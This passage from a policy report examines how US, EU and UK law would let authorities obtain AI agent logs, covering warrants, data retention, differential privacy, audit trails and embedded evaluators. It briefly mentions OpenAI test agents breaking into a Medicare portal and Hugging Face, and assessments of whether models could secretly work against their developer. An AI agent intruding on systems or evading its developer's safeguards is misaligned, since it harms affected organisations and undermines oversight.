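This is still a prediction, because the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published in May, found no federal court decision on whether users can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. A civil ruling from January 2026 points the other way. A judge in *The New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI upheld an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. According to an opinion column in Common Dreams, he reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phone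 calls are wiretapped, because they had voluntarily given OpenAI the content. *Chatrie* makes that reasoning less persuasive in a criminal case. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but objected that the majority gave no clear reason for treating location data differently from bank records. He would ask whether the data are a person's own "papers" or "effects". A saved conversation might pass that test more easily than a technical log the deployer writes to run its service.

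Companies have weaker protection for their own records. US courts generally enforce a regulator's demand for records, without requiring probable cause, if the agency has the legal authority to make it and the demand is relevant and reasonably specific. In September 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The company must usually have a chance to object before it complies, as the Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about police demands to see hotel guest registers. An agency with suitable powers could probably obtain a developer's test logs this way. The main gap is that no US agency has a general power over AI agents.

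### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, adds protections that do not depend on the Constitution. It covers companies that offer communications services, or computer storage and processing, to the public. Police need only a subpoena, which does not require a judge's approval, to obtain basic account details such as names, connection times and payment methods. They need a court order based on specific facts to obtain other customer records, and usually a warrant to obtain the contents of communications.

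Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and responses are contents under this law. US courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end, and some have counted search queries and completed web forms as contents. On this reasoning, a form that an agent fills in for its user would also qualify. The federal government cited the Act in a 2025 warrant application to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the officer may have copied a template. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* reports no published decision that squarely settles whether a chatbot conversation counts.

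The warrant rule also has gaps. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) explains that, on some readings, police need no warrant for content that is more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened. Reading an agent's summary might therefore reduce its protection. The paper proposes a single warrant rule for all content. The Constitution may already require a warrant in these cases, since a federal appeals court required one for email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), and Best Lawyers applies that ruling and *Chatrie* to AI prompts. Company policies matter until the courts decide. OpenAI requires a warrant or equivalent before it gives user content to law enforcement, whereas xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders, according to Pfefferkorn.

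Two features of the Act would help during an attack. A provider may voluntarily hand over content in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, for instance if an agent is disrupting a hospital. The authorities can also order a provider to preserve its existing records while they apply for a warrant. Dincer and Mulvey (2019), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *The government cannot force e-mail companies to copy and save your account*, object that preservation can last up to half a year without a judge's involvement or any required level of suspicion. The ACLU considers the practice unconstitutional. A preservation order does not require a company to create new records, so it would not help with a customer whose provider keeps nothing.

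The Act gives little or no protection to agents that a company runs for its own purposes. A bank's onboarding agent is not a service offered to the public, so its logs fall under banking supervision and the bank's duties to its customers.

### Warrants that start from an event

After an attack, investigators often know the website and the time but not the user. They could ask every large deployer which accounts had an agent on that site at that time. Lawyers call this a reverse warrant, because it starts from an event and works back to a person.

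The Congressional Research Service describes what may be the first reverse warrant for chatbot data. In 2025, an unidentified suspect in a child exploitation case told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the account that had sent this prompt. The prompt was so unusual that it probably matched only one user, whereas a similar warrant for visits to a popular hotel site could match thousands of users, nearly all of them innocent.

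Courts disagree on whether a judge can approve such a broad request. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held in 2024 that a warrant for all phones in an area was an unconstitutional general warrant, and *Chatrie* did not settle the question. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found the last two stages of the *Chatrie* warrant invalid because officers chose whom to examine more closely without returning to a judge. Under their approach, police who received a list of 400 anonymous agent sessions would need a judge's further approval to read the logs of 20 of them, and another approval to learn the users' names.

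If the site and the deployer have both logged the nonce (a one-time value) from an agent's signed request, investigators could ask for the records of that one run instead of searching more broadly.

Companies can also make such warrants ineffective by moving data to users' devices. Warrants for data on phones in a given area grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, according to Pfefferkorn. In July 2025 Google moved this location data to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these requests. A deployer could also store agent logs on its users' devices.

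### Voluntary sharing under the 2015 US law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies that choose to share signs of an attack with each other or the government. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), companies are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes or for disclosing personal information related to a threat. Shared information is exempt from public-records laws, and federal agencies may use it mainly for cybersecurity.

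The Act covers technical evidence such as an attacker's methods and internet addresses. Companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. After the attempt on the US Department of Education's website, for example, a network company could have shared the attack code and the tag in the requests, but sharing a customer's full conversation with an agent would have been much harder to justify. The Act does not compel anyone to share, so a developer can choose not to.

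The law's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and it has lapsed twice since. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Congress extended it again in a temporary funding measure. It now expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns.

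Companies could still share threat data if the law lapsed, but with less protection against lawsuits. Industry groups warn that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, depends on the law. The White House's AI task force is looking for similar protections elsewhere. On 12 November it discussed how banks, energy firms and other critical services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

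### The European Commission's powers over model providers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

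These powers fit the test incidents fairly well. The Commission could ask OpenAI for the logs of the Hugging Face attack, which would show how the model behaved and contain little about any customer. A request for all customers' logs would be harder to justify, because the Commission needs only enough information to assess the provider's compliance and must respect privacy rights. Access to a model under Article 92 shows what the model can do but doesn't reveal what a particular user's agent has done.

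*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's first formal requests asked how providers protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. The Commission maintains that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of their main training run until their retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the doubt about whether the Act covers models still under test also applies to these powers.

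### EU rules on data protection, retention and monitoring

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what deployers may record. A company needs a lawful reason to keep personal data, must collect no more than it needs, and must delete the data when that reason no longer applies. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health information, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that these rules also cover data from which someone could infer sensitive facts. A log showing a search for fertility clinics might therefore count as sensitive data even if the user never mentioned their health. Security is a legitimate reason to keep some logs, but it does not justify keeping everything indefinitely. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act does not adequately address how agents carry personal data from one part of life to another, such as from a private calendar to a workplace.

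Governments face further limits when they order companies to keep data. A 2006 EU directive made phone and internet companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice declared the directive invalid because it covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to crime, and did not adequately limit official access. The Court applied similar reasoning to national retention laws in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016).

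In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court set out exceptions:

- A country facing a genuine and serious threat to national security may order general retention for a limited period, subject to independent review.
- To fight serious crime, it may order retention for particular groups or places, or have companies preserve existing data quickly.
- It may also require general retention of internet addresses for a limited period to fight serious crime.

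A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in 2024, allowed general retention of internet addresses to investigate even ordinary offences, in that case online copyright infringement. Companies must store the addresses separately from other data, so that nobody can use them to build a profile of a person's life.

These cases concerned only records about communications. Agent logs also contain the content, which makes a general retention duty harder to defend. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, so no public benefit can justify it. A government could not avoid these limits by arguing that a deployer is not a phone company, because the 2020 ruling applied the same objection, under the GDPR, to general retention by companies that host online content.

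Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store, or to look actively for illegal activity. Cloud hosts and network companies such as Cloudflare are intermediaries, so an EU country could not order them to inspect all traffic for harmful agents. It could still order them to provide information about a particular customer. It is less clear whether the article protects a deployer, because an agent produces much of its material itself, rather than only storing what users upload.

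### The Investigatory Powers Act and the UK data protection regulator

The UK gives its security authorities broader powers. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 applies to telecommunications operators, a term that includes providers of services that help people create, manage or store communications. A hosted agent probably counts as such a service, though no published court decision has settled the point. To obtain the content of someone's communications, a security authority normally needs a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a senior judge. The government can also order an operator to keep communications data, such as times and addresses, for up to 12 months. These orders do not cover content, so they could preserve evidence that an agent visited a site but not the instruction that sent it there.

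The intelligence services can also obtain data in bulk for national security purposes. A bulk interception warrant must mainly target communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive. To examine the content of messages from someone known to be in Britain, the services generally need a further targeted warrant. A separate warrant lets them collect communications data in bulk, including domestic data. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but required independent approval at the outset and safeguards at every later stage. It found that the UK's previous system did not meet these requirements.

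These powers serve security authorities, while the ICO checks whether companies handle personal data lawfully. In October 2026, the ICO said it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's own AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. It can legally compel answers if companies do not cooperate. But its remit covers only personal data, so other bodies would largely handle a case where an agent damaged a server without touching personal data.

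On 8 October the ICO also opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to have a clear way to identify when an agent is operating, and suggests that they register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. The ICO's aim is to protect personal data, but such an internal register would also help an investigator find out who was responsible for an agent.

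Other parts of data protection law are harder to apply. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of how a company can establish lawful grounds for using data when it cannot know in advance what its agent will collect. Lewis Silkin's *ICO Tech Futures Report* (2026) summarises a January report in which the ICO had already warned that agents may process sensitive data unintentionally, and that it may be hard to tell which of several suppliers is responsible. Malcolm says new guidance is due in spring 2027.

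### Four ways to give authorities access

The effect of the limits above depends on how an authority gets its information. No court has ruled on any of these four designs for agents, so the table gives likely outcomes.

| Design | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of all logs goes to the state | Probably unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful | Unlawful for the content of everyone's logs; the intelligence services can obtain communications data in bulk |
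| Companies must keep logs, and authorities get targeted access | Probably lawful with a warrant for content | Lawful only for limited kinds of data, users or periods | Already possible for communications data; content would need a new law |
| Companies report flagged incidents | Lawful, but a duty to scan customers' logs is doubtful | Lawful if narrow; a general scanning duty probably not | Probably lawful under a new law |
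| Companies provide aggregate statistics | Lawful | Lawful if anonymous | Lawful if anonymous |

A copy of all agent logs would let the state see what everyone uses agents for, without suspicion of anyone. In the United States, this resembles the aerial surveillance of Baltimore that a federal appeals court found unconstitutional in 2021, although agent logs would reveal far more than photographs from a plane. Congress also ended the bulk collection of domestic phone records in 2015. Phone companies now keep the records and must answer specific requests approved by a court. A government would probably defend a new programme on national security grounds, and *Carpenter* expressly left open whether collection for that purpose is constitutional.

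The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Privacy International* (2020) against a British system that made companies pass everyone's traffic and location data to the intelligence services. A copy of all agent logs would be a more serious intrusion because it would include content. EU law stopped applying in the UK at the end of that year, so the UK can be more permissive about bulk communications data than EU countries.

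Retention with targeted access is easier to defend because the records stay with the company and an outsider checks each request. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a comparable law that required banks to keep customer records and report large cash transactions. Users could argue that agent logs are more private than bank records and that forced retention is itself a seizure, as the American Civil Liberties Union argues about preservation orders. A law limited to account details, run identifiers and times would be safer than one requiring companies to store every conversation.

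The same limited law would have the best chance in the EU, especially if companies stored these records separately from the content. The AI Act's minimum retention period is also easier to defend than a general rule because it covers only high-risk uses. A duty to keep full logs of every personal agent would closely resemble the laws that the Court of Justice has rejected. Companies could keep much fuller logs of test agents, but they would still have to protect any personal data the agents came across.

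A duty to report an agent's break-in requires very little customer data. The company can state what its agent did and which system it entered, and a judge can decide later whether investigators may see the user's instructions. Also requiring the company to search every customer's log for incidents would raise legal problems. US law makes this distinction for child sexual abuse material, which online companies must report when they find it but need not look for. US appeals courts have generally accepted evidence from companies that chose to search. If the government ordered the search, the company would probably count as an agent of the state, and the Fourth Amendment would apply. In the EU, the 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* ruling allowed compulsory automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only during a serious threat to national security. A duty to search only the developer's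 own test runs would avoid most of these problems.

Aggregate statistics raise the fewest privacy objections. Data protection law does not apply to truly anonymous totals, and a company's report that its agents handled 40,000 medical appointments in a month would not identify any patient. Totals for small groups are riskier, since "one user in this village booked a psychiatric clinic" may identify someone. An agency would still need a legal power to demand the totals, and they would not help it trace an attacker.

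None of the four designs covers a self-hosted agent that keeps its log only on its owner's computer. Police in the United States generally need a warrant to search that computer, and a regulator normally has no routine power to inspect a private home.

### Companies and data in other countries

Many of the largest deployers are American companies with users almost everywhere. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data it controls wherever the data are stored. A US warrant could therefore cover a German user's agent log on a server in Ireland. Under the GDPR, however, a foreign order alone is not sufficient grounds for sending personal data outside the EU. A company may have to break one law to obey the other unless a treaty or another exception applies.

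European police face the opposite problem. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids US companies to give the content of communications directly to foreign governments, so police must usually ask the US government for help under a treaty, which can take months. The CLOUD Act allows agreements that remove this obstacle for serious crimes. The United States has had one with the UK since October 2022 and one with Australia since January 2024. If a customer's agent had broken into the Medicare portal, Australian police might have been able to use their agreement to obtain the customer's instructions. But the intruder was OpenAI's own test agent, so the American ban on disclosing customers' communications would hardly have applied.

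The EU has also adopted rules that let courts and prosecutors in one member country send orders directly to a service provider in another, or to its representative in the EU. The provider normally has ten days to reply, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules were due to apply from 18 August 2026. They cover communications services and services for which data storage is a defining feature, so it is unclear whether they cover every hosted agent. They do not lift the US ban on disclosing content, an issue on which the EU and the United States have been negotiating an agreement.

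Regulators can reach foreign companies that do business in their markets. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and to systems whose outputs are used there. A company with European customers therefore has good reason to answer the Commission's requests. The Commission has much less influence over a company with no business in the EU. Withdrawing an open-weight model from the market also would not delete copies already downloaded.

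Records are particularly hard to obtain from Chinese companies, which make the best open-weight models and several widely used agents. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the government's approval. Investigators elsewhere would often have to rely on records from the affected websites, cloud hosts and payment companies in their own countries.

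## Answering an authority's questions with less personal data

Privacy law restricts large collections of identifiable records the most, but authorities can answer many of their questions without them. Chan and colleagues argue that an authority should get the minimum its purpose requires, and suggest limiting both the detail and the amount of data it sees. A company could provide totals, de-identified records (without names and similar details) or records that identify the user. It could provide every record, only the results of an approved search, or single records that the authority has a compelling reason to see.

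### Matching access to the question

| Question | Detail | Quantity | Example of what the authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents work in a sector? | Aggregate | No records; the company counts them | 12,400 agents handled health tasks in March |
| Is an attack under way? | De-identified | Results of an approved search | Failed sign-ins at hotel sites in the past hour, with times and addresses |
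| Does a hiring agent discriminate? | De-identified | Results of an approved search | Decisions with each candidate's sex and age band |
| Who is responsible for an action? | Identifiable | One record | The account behind one signed request |
| Did an agent break a rule? | Identifiable | One run | The full log of a disputed booking |

An investigation can start with little personal data and add more. After an attack on hotel sites, a security authority could ask deployers for the sessions that match the attack, with a random code in place of each user. If the evidence pointed to one code, the authority could ask for that user's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a third-party adjudicator approve requests for identifiable records.

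Removing names gives weak protection when the rest of a record is distinctive. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) found in *Unique in the Crowd* that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people whose phone records they studied. An agent's log of a month's errands could be as distinctive. A security authority looking for an attack can avoid much of the risk by asking for technical traces without users' instructions.

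Approved searches can also leak information when combined. Suppose an official asks how many people in a town used an agent to contact a psychiatric clinic, and the answer is 41. The official then asks the same question but excludes one address, and the answer is 40. Both answers are totals, but together they reveal that someone at that address contacted the clinic.

### Totals with random noise

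Differential privacy counters this trick by adding random noise to each answer. It guarantees that including or excluding any one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the factor is about 1.65, so a total reveals little about whether a particular person is in the data.

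For a count, the company usually draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|x|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $b$ is the scale of the noise, and the sensitivity $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the total. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$. Suppose a deployer's true count is 12,400 agents doing health work, and it publishes one noisy total with an epsilon of 0.5.

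| Most agents that one user can add | Scale | Standard deviation | Range of error in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | about 2.8 | within 6 |
| 20 | 20 / 0.5 = 40 | about 57 | within 120 |

An error of 120 is about 1% of the total, which hardly matters to a health regulator. But for a rural county with 30 agents, the same error would be four times the number of agents there, making the answer useless.

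The deployer has to cap how many agents it counts for each user, because otherwise one person could change the total by any amount. But with a cap of 20, someone running 1,200 agents would add only 20 to the total. The deployer could reveal that such users exist by also publishing how many people reached the cap. Each person changes that number by at most one, so it needs little noise, although publishing it also uses up some of the privacy guarantee.

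Repeated reports weaken the guarantee because their epsilons add up. A weekly count with an epsilon of 0.5 would bring the total to 26 in a year, and $e^{26}$ is about 200 billion, so the guarantee would be almost meaningless. If the deployer instead spread a total of 0.5 over 52 weekly reports, each would have a standard deviation of about 2,900, nearly a quarter of the true count. With four quarterly reports, the standard deviation would be about 226, or less than 2%. A regulator that can wait three months gets a much more accurate count for the same loss of privacy.

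Stein and colleagues list other figures that governments could request, such as how often AI applications use tools and what people use them for. They point to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and has the power under a 2017 law to require businesses to answer its surveys. Voluntary requests are quicker to set up, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical. Noise protects users but not the company, because competitors could still learn from accurate totals where it is growing. A government could reduce that problem by publishing only the sum across all companies.

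### Automated summaries of what people do

A count is useful only if the authority already knows what to count. To discover unexpected uses, a company can have an AI model summarise activity without showing staff the underlying records. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's system for this in *Clio*:

1. Claude extracts features such as the topic from each conversation.
2. Software groups similar conversations.
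3. Claude writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details.
4. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations.
5. Claude checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify someone.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reproduced the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. On real data, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation had looked suspicious enough to reveal the network.

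The 94% figure measures how well Clio recovers broad topics in synthetic data. It gives little evidence of how well Clio detects rare or disguised misuse, and the minimum group size removes rare cases by design. For safety work, Anthropic allows a small number of authorised staff to trace results back to accounts, so Clio then no longer hides individuals from the company. A version for agents would also have to summarise what the agents do, because a harmless instruction can lead to a hacking attempt.

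Clio also relies on several imperfect filters and has no mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy. Google researchers proposed a version with such a guarantee in *Urania* (2025). It adds noise when grouping conversations, and it describes each group using keywords that enough people share. This loses detail, especially about uncommon uses.

A regulator could ask a deployer to run either system and send back the summaries. For customers with no-retention contracts, the deployer would have to extract the features before deleting each conversation, and customers might reasonably object that keeping those features is also retention.

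### Logs held by an independent custodian

The methods above leave the logs with the deployer, which might delete or alter them. An independent custodian could instead hold a copy that the deployer could not tamper with. The deployer would encrypt its logs before sending them and split the key between the custodian and a court, so that neither could read anything alone. After an incident, the court could approve decrypting the logs of one run, without letting officials browse the rest.

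Chan and colleagues mention a related idea, the data trust, in which users or their accountable representatives decide who may use the data. That would suit research and statistics but work badly for investigations, because a suspect's representative would have good reason to refuse access.

A custodian that held every customer's log would raise much the same legal problem as general retention by companies, and it would be an attractive target for thieves. A custodian for developers' own test runs is easier to justify, because those logs contain little about customers. Storage would be affordable. At the $0.02 per gigabyte per month assumed earlier, storing the roughly 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching would cost about $1 million a month. But the custodian would hold only what the developer sent, and somebody would still have to search it.

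### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The US stock market already has a very large central store of trading records. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators took almost five months to publish an account of it. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options. It takes in several hundred billion records on a typical trading day. Its budget for 2024 was close to $250 million, several times what the SEC had expected when it approved the plan in 2016.

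The original design also required brokers to send customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Brokers' associations and members of Congress objected that one breach could expose millions of investors. In 2020 the SEC let brokers replace the Social Security number with a code that is the same for each investor at every broker. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most individual American investors. A regulator can still use the code to follow one trader across several brokers, and ask a broker for the name if the trades look illegal.

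Investors who sued the SEC in a Texas federal court in 2024 argue that recording everyone's trades without suspicion is an unlawful search. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how exchanges and brokers should share the cost.

The most useful lesson for agents is that regulators gave up names but kept the ability to link records. This approach would be harder to copy, because deployers usually know their customers by an email address or a payment card and have no common number they could turn into a code for each customer. Agent logs are also less tidy than trading records. An order to sell 100 shares has a few fixed fields, while a user's instruction may mention an illness or a relative's name.

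### Suspicious activity reports

Banks use nearly the opposite arrangement, keeping their customers' records and sending the government reports on transactions they find suspicious. US banks must generally report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they suspect it involves crime. They usually have 30 days to do so and are not allowed to tell the customer. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects the reports, received about 4.7 million from banks and other financial firms in the 2024 fiscal year.

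It is harder to say how many of these reports the authorities use. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks in 2018. In 2017, the banks' monitoring produced about 16 million alerts, and they filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all the reports, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

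The industry wants fewer duties, and its figure probably understates how often the reports are used, because investigators can search the government's database without contacting the bank. In 2023, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, reported that the main suspect in more than 80% of the cases they had opened in the previous three years already appeared in a report under the same law. That figure includes routine reports of large cash transactions as well as reports of suspicious ones. A report can therefore be useful even if nobody reads it when it arrives, but this requires keeping millions of reports about named people, most of whom will never be charged.

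Deployers could send similar reports about suspicious runs, and the authority would receive nothing about most users. There could still be many reports. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate assumed earlier for detectors, a deployer with a million runs a day would wrongly flag about 365,000 runs a year. Banks also have a reason to report doubtful cases, since they risk penalties for missing a crime and seldom suffer for an unnecessary report. Deployers would probably respond to similar penalties in the same way. Requiring a person to review each alert, and the first report to give a code instead of a name, would limit the harm to innocent users.

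### Inspectors inside companies

An outsider can also read records on a company's premises and report only the conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI began such arrangements in autumn 2026, after both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

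Six METR employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, with access to internal systems roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data is off limits, and that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data only among the subjects that Anthropic may redact, which would leave open whether METR can see any. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three tiers, needs approval to publish.

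These rights clearly improve on earlier practice. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks and terms differ.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
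| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a wider review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
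| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access, depending on the task, to source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

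Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors in OpenAI's programme seem able to talk to employees and that none can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but points out that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The post also quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something,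 Apollo can say so.

Inspectors can find things that a company's public account leaves out. Over about 11 weeks, in a project separate from the new embedded team, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

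The volume of records is another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on AI agents for much of their reading, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An inspector with full access to billions of runs would face the same problem.

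None of these assessments covers what customers' agents do on other organisations' systems. METR's work on the training run may uncover incidents like those of 2026, and its proposed review of OpenAI's monitoring could show how likely the company is to notice others. But a hospital regulator could not use either to learn how agents behave in hospitals. The assessors also work under contracts with the companies and do not act for any authority. Transluce's unredacted findings, for example, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could give a regulator the same findings, or let the regulator choose the assessor.

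### Single attackers and false totals

Methods that hide individuals also hide individual attackers. A differentially private total barely changes when one person joins or leaves the data, so it cannot show whether one criminal is among the users. Clio's minimum group size has a similar effect. A security authority can detect a mass attack from de-identified traces, but finding the person behind it requires someone to open a record that leads to an account. In the Medicare case, a monthly count of visits by OpenAI's agents to Australian government sites would have included the intrusion as one visit among many.

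Totals also depend on companies reporting accurately. A company that wanted fewer inspections could undercount on purpose, and an honest one can overlook incidents in its own records, as OpenAI at first overlooked the Medicare breach.

An inspector could test a company's total by sampling its runs. If the company has wrongly classified 1% of them, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The inspector would read 300 runs instead of millions, and the regulator would not need to see any. However, the inspector can sample only the runs that the company has kept.

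An authority needs a count from someone other than the deployer to find runs missing from the deployer's records. Hotels could report how many signed requests they received from a deployer's agents in a month, and the deployer could report how many its agents sent to them. If the hotels' total is higher, the deployer's records are incomplete or someone has stolen its key. The authority can learn this by comparing the two totals, before it asks for anyone's log.

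## The government bodies that oversee AI and what they can see

A public body would have to collect both the hotels' totals and a deployer's before anyone could compare them. No government has given a public body that job. Regulators and security authorities each oversee part of what agents do, mostly under laws that predate agents. The bodies that know most about AI models tend to have the least power to demand information.

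### The US centre that tests AI models

The US government's main source of expertise on advanced AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the standards institute in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. The name changed because President Trump wants the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

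CAISI tests what models can do, and developers take part voluntarily. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let CAISI assess early versions of their models before release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework for such reviews, with government access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies outside the official briefing would struggle to decide whether to join.

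In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Export controls can keep a model off the market, but they do not give officials a record of what agents running on it have done.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has no permanent head. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of models, and Congress began asking why in August.

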